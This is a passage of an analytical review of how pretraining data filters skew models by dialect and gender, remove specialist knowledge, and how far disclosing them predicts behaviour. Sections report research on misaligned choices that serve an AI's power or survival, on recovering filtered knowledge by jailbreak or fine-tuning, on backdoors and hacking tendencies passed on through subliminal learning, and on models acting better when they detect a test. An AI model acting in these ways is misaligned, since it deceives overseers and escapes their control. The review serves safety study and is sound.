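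Their study included no unfiltered crawl, so it can't show whether the left-leaning majority came from the web, the choice of sources or some feature that all the filters share. They also compared the opinions in the data with those the models expressed and found a correlation of 0.88 across the eight issues. But because the training sets were so alike, a model's opinions might correlate almost as well with a set it wasn't trained on. The result is consistent with models learning opinions from their training data, but it doesn't show that a different filter would have changed the opinions the models expressed.

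### From skewed text to a skewed model

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind ran the most direct test of the second step in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They scored C4's documents with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, and removed those above one of three thresholds, which left 85%, 57% or 22% of the documents. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each version and measured its loss, which is higher when a model predicts text less accurately.

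Filtering raised the model's loss on every group's text tested, but more for some groups than others. Loss rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English, widening an existing gap, since the unfiltered model already predicted the White-aligned tweets better. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women. Among sentences about ethnic groups, loss rose most on those about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

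This is good evidence that a toxicity filter can skew a model, although it has limits. The models were small and had no post-training. The comparison model was trained on all of C4 rather than on a random sample the size of the filtered datasets, so some of the general rise in loss may be due to the filtered models having less data. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, which is only indirectly related to how well an assistant would answer someone writing in African American English.

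Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar harm when they applied four methods for reducing toxic output to OpenAI's already trained GPT-2. One method trained the model further on harmless comments, and the others intervened while it generated text or chose among its outputs. Under one method, perplexity (a measure derived from loss) rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. Crowdworkers also judged that the models' continuations lost more quality when the prompts were in African American English.

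Xu and colleagues did not filter any pretraining data, although Stranisci and colleagues cite this result as evidence about filtering. The result matters mainly for its explanation, which is that people who labelled comments for toxicity had often misjudged African American English, and systems trained on those labels repeated the mistake. A pretraining filter built on the same labels would probably repeat it too.

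Many other works assume the second step. Dodge and colleagues described poor performance on text by and about minorities as "a direct consequence" of removing such text, but they did not train a model to test this. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) likewise treats uneven filtering as a reason to expect chatbots to handle minority dialects badly. Deas and colleagues, Lucy and colleagues, and Gururangan and colleagues measured only text, so their work on quality classifiers does not show whether the differences by class, region and occupation carry over into a finished model.

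### Protecting the groups that abuse targets

A defender of safety filters can reply that abusive text often names the group it targets. If many of the web pages that mention lesbians are pornographic or hateful, even a perfect filter will remove a larger share of those pages than of pages that mention most other groups. Unequal retention rates alone would therefore not show that a filter is faulty, and a model trained on the remaining text might treat lesbians better.

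Dodge and colleagues' own figures give this reply some support. They read a small sample of removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% and 36% respectively to be neither offensive nor sexual. By that count most were offensive or sexual, although the harmless ones included pages about same-sex marriage. Deas and colleagues' readers also found text in African American English stereotyping or inappropriate less often in C4 than in the version without the word list. However, the readers agreed about which texts were stereotyping hardly more often than they would have by chance.

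Welbl and colleagues tested whether filtering made their models less toxic by giving them the beginnings of tweets and having people rate the continuations for toxicity, from 0 to 1. After the strictest filtering, average toxicity fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for prompts in African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for prompts in White-aligned English. With only 100 continuations per model and dialect, the difference between the dialects could be due to chance. The filtered model was apparently less abusive towards people writing in African American English but worse at predicting their language, so a developer who reported only one of these effects would mislead readers.

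The filters' errors weaken the reply. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences they read. That figure probably overstates the error rate, because the researchers selected sentences on which automatic systems disagreed. All four filters also passed an advertisement that one student considered demeaning to sex workers. A filter can remove harmless text about a group and still leave in text that demeans it. Less biased classifiers could in principle remove less of the harmless text without giving up the protection.

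### What a disclosure would have had to contain

The table gives the lowest disclosure level that would have let an outsider predict the direction of each main finding. Level 3 covers a filter's criteria and thresholds, level 4 covers its retention rates, and level 7 covers access to the data.

| Study | Finding | Lowest level | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and colleagues | C4's word list removes more African American English | 4 | Retention by dialect |
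| Stranisci and colleagues | C4's list flags transgender mentions more often, but a slur list does not | 4 | Retention by gender identity for each list |
| Gururangan and colleagues | Writing from richer, urban areas scores higher | 3 | The collections used as good examples |
| Lucy and colleagues | English classifiers give Asian pages low scores | 4 | Retention by region |
| Deas and colleagues | Most newer filters disfavour African American English | 4 | Retention by dialect |
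| Stranisci and Hardmeier | Harm filters remove more text about women, and quality filters more about men | 4 | Retention by gender for each filter |
| Ceron and colleagues | Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones | 7 | The retained text |
| Welbl and colleagues | Toxicity filtering makes a model worse at African American English | 3 | The name of the classifier, whose bias researchers had already documented |
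| Xu and colleagues | Detoxifying a trained model has a similar effect | 3 | The labelled comments behind the method |

Gururangan and colleagues made their prediction at level 3. They knew which collections OpenAI had used, and before running the classifier they expected schools in wealthier, better-educated and urban areas to score higher. Such predictions can fail even when researchers have the filter itself, as Lucy and colleagues' mistaken guess about organisations shows. A classifier can also favour text for reasons that its description doesn't suggest. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a classifier trained to recognise text like a set of instruction data rated shorter text as higher quality.

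Retention rates would have shown most of the findings directly, but only if the developer had counted the relevant groups. Reflection's breakdown of Beam's data by subject, for example, would not show a gap between dialects. To check a group the developer had not counted, an outsider would need the word lists and classifiers at level 5.

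## How filters change what models know and do

The most direct way to test the first premise is to pretrain several models that differ only in how researchers filtered their text, and compare them. Pretraining is expensive, so most of these experiments use models with fewer than seven billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. At that size, filtering can leave a model without certain knowledge or without a concept that later training relies on, or change what it learns about how AI systems behave.

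### Quality filters and toxicity filters

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on text selected by date, source, quality and toxicity. Their quality filter scored pages by how closely they resembled sources such as Wikipedia and books, and their toxicity filter used Perspective API. Before testing each model on a task, they fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a smaller set of examples of that task. They reported scores relative to a model pretrained on the unfiltered dataset.

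Removing the lowest-quality 9% of C4 raised average results on question-answering tests by 2.5%, and removing 54% still raised them by 0.7%. Toxicity filtering lowered average results by 2.0% when it removed 24% of the text and by 2.7% when it removed 39%. Having less text can't fully explain the drop, because quality filtering also removed text but raised results.

Toxicity filtering made models less likely to produce toxic writing but worse at recognising it. Quality filtering made them better at recognising it but also more likely to produce it. One possible reason is that the quality classifier favoured books, which contain more profanity and sexual content than most web pages. But removing the highest-quality text also increased toxic output, so this can't be the whole explanation.

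The filter's effect on a subject did not always match the classifier's rating of its text. Academic and biomedical writing got low quality scores, yet removing the lowest-scoring 9% of pages raised results on academic and biomedical questions by more than 6%. Results on questions about books fell by 2.2%, even though books scored highly.

Quality filters may matter less for larger models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) considers developers with plenty of computing power but little fresh text. In its experiments, junk did little harm to sufficiently large models, which learned useful information even from very noisy text. This seems to conflict with the DCLM experiments, in which the choice of "good" examples clearly affected a model's scores. The supply of text probably explains much of the difference. The DCLM team had far more text than it needed, so each page of junk took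 the place of a better one. When text is scarce, a strict filter leaves the developer with less to train on.

### Knowledge that filtering removes

The clearest effects come from filters aimed at specialist knowledge, which a model learns from a small part of its training text. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without their filter to remove text related to biological weapons. They tested the models on public multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology.

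Those questions were flawed, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right. The researchers dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second test in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model on the first test and no better than chance on the second. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

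A similar experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point lead over guessing. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly.

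Differences in filtering and measurement could explain the gap between these results. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, while the Anthropic team chose a threshold that preserved the model's other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues also trained their unfiltered model until it answered half of the original questions correctly, so filtering had more knowledge to remove.

The Anthropic team also found that a classifier's accuracy poorly predicts its value as a filter. One classifier scored best on artificial test documents. But when the team used it to recheck the documents that the chosen classifier had flagged, the resulting model did slightly better on hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered text.

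In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. One filter removed whole documents that a classifier labelled medical. Another kept each document but replaced its medical tokens with a blank marker. They estimated that the largest models trained with document filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. With token replacement, the fraction was less than one seven-thousandth.

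The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology but left their knowledge of other subjects intact. The token-filtered models gave far fewer correct answers to common health questions, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

Token filtering probably works better than document filtering because models can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford note that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from short phrases in English documents. A document filter leaves medical sentences in pages that are mostly about something else, unless the developer sets it so strictly that it also discards a lot of harmless text.

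### Missing knowledge and trained refusal

A model may give equally unhelpful answers whether it lacks a fact or has learned to withhold it. Post-training can teach a model to refuse requests on a subject, but the knowledge remains in its parameters. People can often recover it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the refusal, or by fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. If a filter kept the knowledge out of pretraining, there is much less to recover.

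Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers to specialist questions, as a search tool might, the models answered well. Models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, did badly on this test. Filtering and circuit breaking together protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by a supplied passage.

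A developer may still want a filtered model to refuse questions rather than answer with nonsense. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests. The model filtered by token replacement refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model filtered by document refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

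Their explanation is that refusal training only requires the token-filtered model to separate words it has learned to predict from words it hasn't. That makes it easy to refuse a whole subject, but finer distinctions are harder. Internal signals in the filtered models were less useful than those in the unfiltered model for telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out both might therefore struggle to train the model to discuss one and refuse the other.

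### Concepts that later training needs

Filtering out toxic text works differently because toxicity depends less on specialist facts than on how a model uses ordinary words. A model may also need examples of abuse before post-training can teach it to avoid abuse.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested this with one-billion-parameter models in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the training text, so the totals ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table shows toxicity on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

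| Correction after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while the model generates text. It works best if the model represents toxicity separately from other ideas. In a toy experiment with artificial sequences, patterns that appeared less often in training had internal representations that overlapped more with those of other patterns. Results from larger models were consistent with this. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity identified toxic text slightly more accurately when the training data included 4chan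 posts.

The result casts doubt on removing all toxic text, but it doesn't support keeping all of it, since the benefit began to shrink above 10%. Strong steering also damaged general text prediction more in the model trained with 4chan posts, although weak steering did almost no damage. Training on example answers, a standard part of post-training, gave only a small advantage. 4chan is also an extreme source, so the experiment shows little about borderline pages, which are most of the hard cases for real filters.

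Longpre and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues had both found that toxicity filters reduce toxic output. The new result doesn't contradict them, because the uncorrected models of Li, Chen and colleagues also became more toxic as the researchers added 4chan posts. The ranking reversed only after correction, so the findings differ because of when the researchers measured toxicity.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about harmful requests in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They then gave all the models the same kind of safety training and fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

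A model pretrained on all the text complied with harmful requests 38.8% of the time, while one pretrained only on the safest text, with a score of 0, complied 43.8% of the time. The safest text also covered fewer subjects, which may have contributed to the increase. The researchers then added material in stages. Compliance fell to 33.6% after they added rewritten versions of the moderately harmful text with context and warnings, to 25.1% after they added dialogues in which an assistant refused harmful requests, and to 20.0% after they added educational texts about why such requests are harmful.

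To reconcile this with their own success, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but not against general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply, which a model can show without specialist facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. The distinction fits the experiments so far, but nobody has tested it by filtering against both in one set of otherwise identical large models.

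### What models learn about AI systems

Web text includes many descriptions of AI systems, from research papers to films about murderous machines. A model post-trained or prompted to act as an AI assistant might use these descriptions to predict how an assistant would act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens.

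For one model, the researchers used a word list to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines. The list flagged 9.3% of documents in the main pretraining stage, and the researchers replaced them with repeats of other documents to keep the amount of text constant. For two more models, they left the text unfiltered and added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as an action that served the AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes.

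| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios matching the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model only weakly preferred the better action, and the model with added bad examples had no preference on the matching scenarios. Filtering strengthened the preference, but good examples strengthened it far more, and combining the two gave about the same result as good examples alone. This fits the idea that models learn what to expect of an AI assistant, since the filter removed most descriptions of AI behaviour without supplying better ones.

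The good examples also helped in scenarios where the researchers had written no matching documents, so the model had not simply memorised answers. However, the researchers trained each version only once, and they tested the models on choosing between two written options, which is much simpler than acting as an agent over many steps.

### How long the effects last

Commercial models go through extensive post-training, which could erase differences created by filters. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training and then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on the bad examples made more misaligned choices than the unfiltered one before post-training but fewer afterwards, perhaps because the examples made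 the behaviour easier to correct, as with toxicity.

Post-training can also hide an effect without removing it. Maini and colleagues compared a model pretrained on ordinary web text with one pretrained using their full set of safety methods. Before post-training, the ordinary model went along with 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model with 11%. Safety training reduced both rates to similar, low levels. When the researchers then fine-tuned both models on mathematics, the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled, while the safety-pretrained model's rose only slightly. Testing the models only right after safety training would have missed this difference.

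Some effects of how pretraining data is selected persist even after fine-tuning on directly relevant text. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022 and fine-tuned them on tasks from particular years. Even when the fine-tuning data came from the same year as the test, scores fell by an average of 0.4 points for each year between the pretraining text and the test. Each year between the fine-tuning data and the test lowered scores more, by about 2.8 points.

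The experiments' results differ most on whether someone can deliberately restore filtered knowledge. The table compares three attempts to do this by fine-tuning on specialist text. The third comes from *DETER* (2026), which tests filtering combined with training updates that push a model away from a subject.

| Study | Largest model (parameters) | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
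| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Correct answers to specialist biology questions | Filtering still resisted after 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Prediction of medical articles | Undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing a leading post-training method, and undoing token replacement took 13 times as many |
| *DETER* | 1.03 billion | Prediction of medical articles | Fine-tuning undid filtering alone after about 100,000 tokens |

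Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the studies measured. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, but answering specialist questions requires particular facts. The two studies that measured prediction found document filtering less durable than O'Brien and colleagues did. Scale may matter too, since O'Brien and colleagues used a larger model and far more pretraining text. No published experiment has applied both measures to the same large model, so it is unclear how much each factor contributes.

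Even the most favourable result has limits. The fine-tuning by O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens, which they acknowledge is not a very large amount, and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They think collecting good specialist text would be harder for an attacker than the fine-tuning itself. The evidence on unintentional changes is clearer. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

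A text's effect on a model also depends on when it appears in training. Tice and colleagues added stories of well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of training before post-training. The finished model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% they got by spreading ten times as many such documents through all of pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that safety-related text at the end of pretraining changed how much later preference training weakened a model's refusals. One pass through 219 million tokens of this text produced most of the effect.

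In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the safety methods began but kept the methods and data sources the same. Models were often most robust when the researchers started with safe text alone and introduced the other methods after 20% to 60% of pretraining. Two developers could therefore use the same filters and sources but end up with different models. A disclosure that covered only the main pretraining stage could omit a small amount of text added later that had a large effect.

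### From small experiments to current models

The evidence on larger models is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical text had a greater effect as models grew, and Longpre and colleagues found that the age of the text mattered more for a model of 1.5 billion parameters than for one of 20 million. But if large models can extract useful information from noisy text, they might also learn a filtered subject from the few documents that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering, whether models could infer dangerous knowledge from harmless text, and whether filtering one subject might damage another.

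Developers already use such filters in released models. OpenAI wrote in the model card for its 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered harmful content from pretraining, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering has become the preferred safeguard for AI models of biology, and the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out data on certain viruses.

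Reflection filtered the pretraining data for Beam, a language model released in 2026, and also gave the model safety post-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says the filters removed sexual content and unnecessary personal data, but its account of them includes no measurement of their effect on the model. To separate that effect from the effect of post-training, Reflection would have to pretrain a second model without the filters and put it through the same later stages.

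## How far disclosure would let outsiders anticipate behaviour

Outsiders can't pretrain a second model to measure what a developer's filters did, so they have to rely on a description of the filters, tests of the finished model, or both. The argument for a mandate holds only if the description would help them predict the model's behaviour and tests alone would not reveal the same things as easily.

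### How well data predicts results

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how well small experiments predict which of two datasets will produce the better large model. The researchers prepared 25 datasets that differed in their sources, removal of duplicates and quality filters. They pretrained models of 14 sizes on each dataset, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points per size. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better model at a small size also did so at 1 billion parameters, based on average performance across ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

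Results from small models of 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better large model in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 predictions were wrong. Training each small model takes roughly 2% of the computing power needed for the large one. Some benchmarks were much easier to predict than others. Tiny models were enough for a set of easy school science questions, but only models close to full size helped for a reading test with yes-or-no answers.

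Filtering and other data choices therefore have fairly regular effects on general ability. But to predict these effects, an outsider needs the text itself, or the filtering code and a public crawl to run it on. The experiments also provide no evidence about bias or safety, and none of the models had post-training.

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, came closer to testing how well documentation predicts behaviour. They recorded facts about 92 open models, including the shares of web text, code and books in the training data, and trained a statistical model to predict benchmark scores from them. Its average error was 3% to 28% lower, depending on the benchmark, than that of predictions based only on a model's size and number of training tokens. The error fell from 4.0 to 3.5 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 9.5 to 6.9 on Lambada, a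 test of predicting the last word of a passage.

These are modest gains, and some of them came from details of the models' architecture and from text the models had generated. None of the recorded facts described a filter. Still, the shares of broad categories of data yielded some usable rules. For example, models trained on 15–25% code had the best balance of performance on programming and language tasks, and small models that Liu and colleagues trained as a check largely confirmed this. Developers don't always publish even that much detail. Islam and Zaman found that the report on the first Llama model listed its data sources and their shares, while later Llama reports gave only broader descriptions or shares by category.

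### Four kinds of prediction

The evidence supports some predictions much better than others. The table rates four of them and gives the lowest level on the ladder of disclosure that would be useful for each.

| Prediction | Evidence | Disclosure level needed | What could upset the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks specialist knowledge of a subject | Strong, though only from models of up to 6.9 billion parameters | 2 to identify the subject, 4 to judge how much text is gone | Later training on the subject |
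| The model handles one group's language worse than another's | Moderate for the direction, weak for the size of the gap | 4, with retention rates by group | Weighting and post-training |
| A benchmark score overstates the model's ability | Moderate | 3 for the rule used to find test questions, 7 to look for them | Reworded copies of the questions |
| The model has certain opinions or dispositions | Weak | No level is enough by itself | Added text and post-training |

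Missing knowledge is the easiest effect to predict because a filter aimed at a subject removes most of the documents that teach it. A biology company can already tell where to look for gaps from a stated purpose such as "we removed text about biological weapons". Retention rates would also help outsiders anticipate losses that the developer didn't intend. These rates are more useful with page counts, because a filter that keeps 5% of the pages on a subject leaves 50,000 if there were a million, but only 50 if there were a thousand.

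The share of each social group's text that a filter keeps suggests which group a model will serve worse, but the only direct test of whether toxicity filtering leads to a skewed model used small models without post-training. Shen and colleagues point out that developers can also correct a skew after filtering, by giving more weight to text representing minority views or adjusting the training method. They conclude that representative data is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model.

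Benchmark contamination is a different kind of problem, because the worry is that the filter missed text it was supposed to remove. Shen and colleagues consider a description of the data processing the minimum disclosure needed to assure outsiders that training and test data don't overlap. To check whether particular test questions were in the training data, outsiders need a way to search it. They can also look for signs of contamination in a model's answers, but these can mislead, since models sometimes reproduce word for word a passage that was not in their training data.

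Opinions are harder to predict from filters. In a study of political content by Ceron and colleagues, the average correlation between any two of the four pretraining datasets was 0.96 across eight policy issues, so an outsider could have guessed the direction of a model's opinions without knowing which dataset the developer used. Filtering may affect the strength of those opinions, since the two least curated datasets differed from the Olmo 3 data in the strength of their political leaning on foreign and economic policy. The correlation between model and data was 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model and its main pretraining data, but 0.66 for Pythia, an older model that gave so many invalid answers that the true figure could be around zero.

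The example answers used to post-train Olmo 3 leaned further left than its main pretraining data, with 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with 1.8. Disclosing only the pretraining data would therefore have understated how far the data as a whole leaned left.

A model's dispositions towards people and power are also hard to anticipate from a description of the filter alone. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding stories about well-behaved AI changed a model's choices more than filtering out discussion of AI did. Even a complete description of the filter would have left out the change that had the larger effect.

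### Traits that a description of the data misses

A model can also pick up traits that no reader would find in its training text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers containing anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal, although its fine-tuning data never mentions them.

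If this happened readily in pretraining, descriptions of content would be a poor guide to behaviour. But Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It appeared when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. In one experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the opening instructions matched those used in fine-tuning, but in only 13% without any opening instructions. The rate before fine-tuning was about 9%.

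Other results suggest a wider effect, at least in fine-tuning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed to the student model in all eight new fine-tuning tasks. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more complex behaviour can also transfer, including a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger) and a tendency to hack, but that the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between Olmo and Qwen, two unrelated model families.

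These experiments give little reason to expect the same effect in pretraining, because they all used fine-tuning, whereas pretraining changes every parameter. If the effect does occur in pretraining, it would most likely come from synthetic text generated by a closely related model. Naming that model would then be more informative than describing what the text is about.

More generally, how data looks is a limited guide to its effects. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned.

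Post-training adds more uncertainty because it can hide or even reverse the effects of pretraining. Someone who knew only the pretraining data Tice and colleagues used would probably have expected the model trained on stories of AI behaving badly to end up worse than the unfiltered one, but it ended up better.

### What outsiders can already work out

Developers' data is not entirely secret, because released models contain traces of it. One source of these traces is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which many companies publish even when they keep the model private. The usual kind starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token, so the order of the joins reflects how common each pair was in the text the developer used to build the tokenizer.

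Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned this into a way of estimating the mix of languages and subjects. Suppose that category i makes up a share αᵢ of the text, and that a pair of pieces p occurs cᵢ(p) times in a standard-sized sample of that category. If the tokenizer joined the pair m at some step, m must have been at least as common in the mixture as every other pair:

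Σ αᵢcᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢcᵢ(p)

Each step gives many such inequalities, with counts updated for the earlier joins. The researchers used a computer to find the shares that came closest to satisfying them all. They estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's was code. Those models are now outdated, but the method applies to any tokenizer of this type whose list of joins is public.

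Later work extracts finer detail. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, estimated the frequency of individual tokens. In tests where they knew the true frequencies, the average error was as low as 3%, but it reached 24% at worst, when they calibrated the method on a single, poorly matched type of text. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, used rare tokens to judge whether a particular dataset had gone into a tokenizer. A generally rare string becomes a token only if it occurs often enough in the tokenizer's training data, so its presence in the vocabulary suggests that the developer used a dataset full of it. Testing the language model itself for this is less reliable, and they cite earlier work in which many such tests did little better than chance.

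A tokenizer may not reflect the data used to train the model, though, because developers can build it from a different collection or borrow it from another model. Hayase and colleagues found that the first 100,000 joins in Llama 3's tokenizer came from GPT-3.5's, so only the last 27,744 held information about Meta's own choices.

Other methods infer the training data from the model itself. Liu and colleagues gave pretrained models an empty prompt, collected 5,000 to 10,000 pieces of text from each and sorted them by type. The share of web-like text correlated at 0.92 with the share in the real training data. This method works for models without post-training, but companies often don't release those models. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's parameters before and after fine-tuning, then searched public text for documents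 that would produce a similar change. On a news-sorting task, a model trained on the documents found this way reached 80% accuracy, against 65% with random documents and 88% for the benchmark the method aimed to match. This method provides information about fine-tuning data but not about pretraining data.

These techniques estimate what data a developer used but don't show what a filter removed. If a tokenizer contains little Somali, the filter may have rejected Somali pages or the crawl may have had few of them. An outsider could compare the estimate with a public crawl, but only by assuming that the developer started from that crawl. If the developer disclosed its retention rates, outsiders would not have to guess how much the filter removed.

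### Testing the model instead

Critics of disclosure can argue that outsiders should test the model itself and ignore how it was trained. Users care about what a model does, whatever the cause. A test measures the combined effect of filters, weighting, synthetic text and post-training, and outsiders don't have to trust the developer's account. They can also directly compare models from companies that describe their data differently.

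For common uses this is right. A law firm that wants to know whether a model drafts good French contracts would learn more by asking it for some than by reading a table of retention rates. Even with the data in hand, Magnusson and colleagues picked the wrong dataset in a fifth of pairs when they relied on small models, and testing two finished models would settle most of those cases. Disclosure is useful mainly where people wouldn't think to run the right test, or where the result would not stay valid.

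Rare subjects are one such case. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model answers about half the questions in a field correctly, estimating its accuracy to within five percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 385 questions. Testing 1,000 specialist fields would take 385,000. If a table of retention rates identified 20 fields in which the filter had removed unusually large amounts of text, testers could start with 7,700 questions on those fields. This reduction matters less now that language models can write and grade questions cheaply, but someone still has to check the answers in fields where models are unreliable. The table would also help only if the developer had measured retention separately for each field.

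Another difficulty is that a model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave better during the test or pretend not to know something. Disclosure of filtering helps somewhat with hidden knowledge, because a model can't later reveal facts it never learned or worked out. It helps much less with dispositions, which testers would most expect a model to hide.

Testing is weakest when a company will train the model further. In earlier work, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after being fine-tuned on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) extended that work and found similar effects under a range of conditions. A clean test result for the original model therefore may not apply to an adapted version, though outsiders couldn't have predicted this change from a description of the pretraining filters either.

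Disclosure has a clearer advantage for predicting what a model knows. Filtering and circuit breaking can both make a model fail questions on a subject, but in experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, fine-tuning on ordinary text undid only the circuit breaking. A customer could have predicted this difference by knowing which method the developer had used, but not from the original test scores alone.

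### A model that fails in one field

Suppose a company is building an assistant for vets and wants to use an open-weight model. The model does well on most animal medicine but fails on poisoning by organophosphates, a group of pesticides chemically related to nerve agents. Out of 400 questions on this topic, it refuses to answer about half and gets most of the others wrong.

The developer might have filtered out the relevant pages, perhaps while trying to remove text about chemical weapons. It might instead have left the knowledge in place and trained the model to refuse, which produced the wrong answers as a side effect. It could also have removed the knowledge after pretraining. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes one such method, which concentrates dangerous knowledge in a subset of a model's parameters so that a developer can easily remove it. Refusals alone don't show which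 method the developer used, because developers can also train a filtered model to refuse questions about what it doesn't know.

The table shows what the company could learn from each level of disclosure, using invented figures.

| Level | What the developer discloses | What the company can conclude |
|---|---|---|
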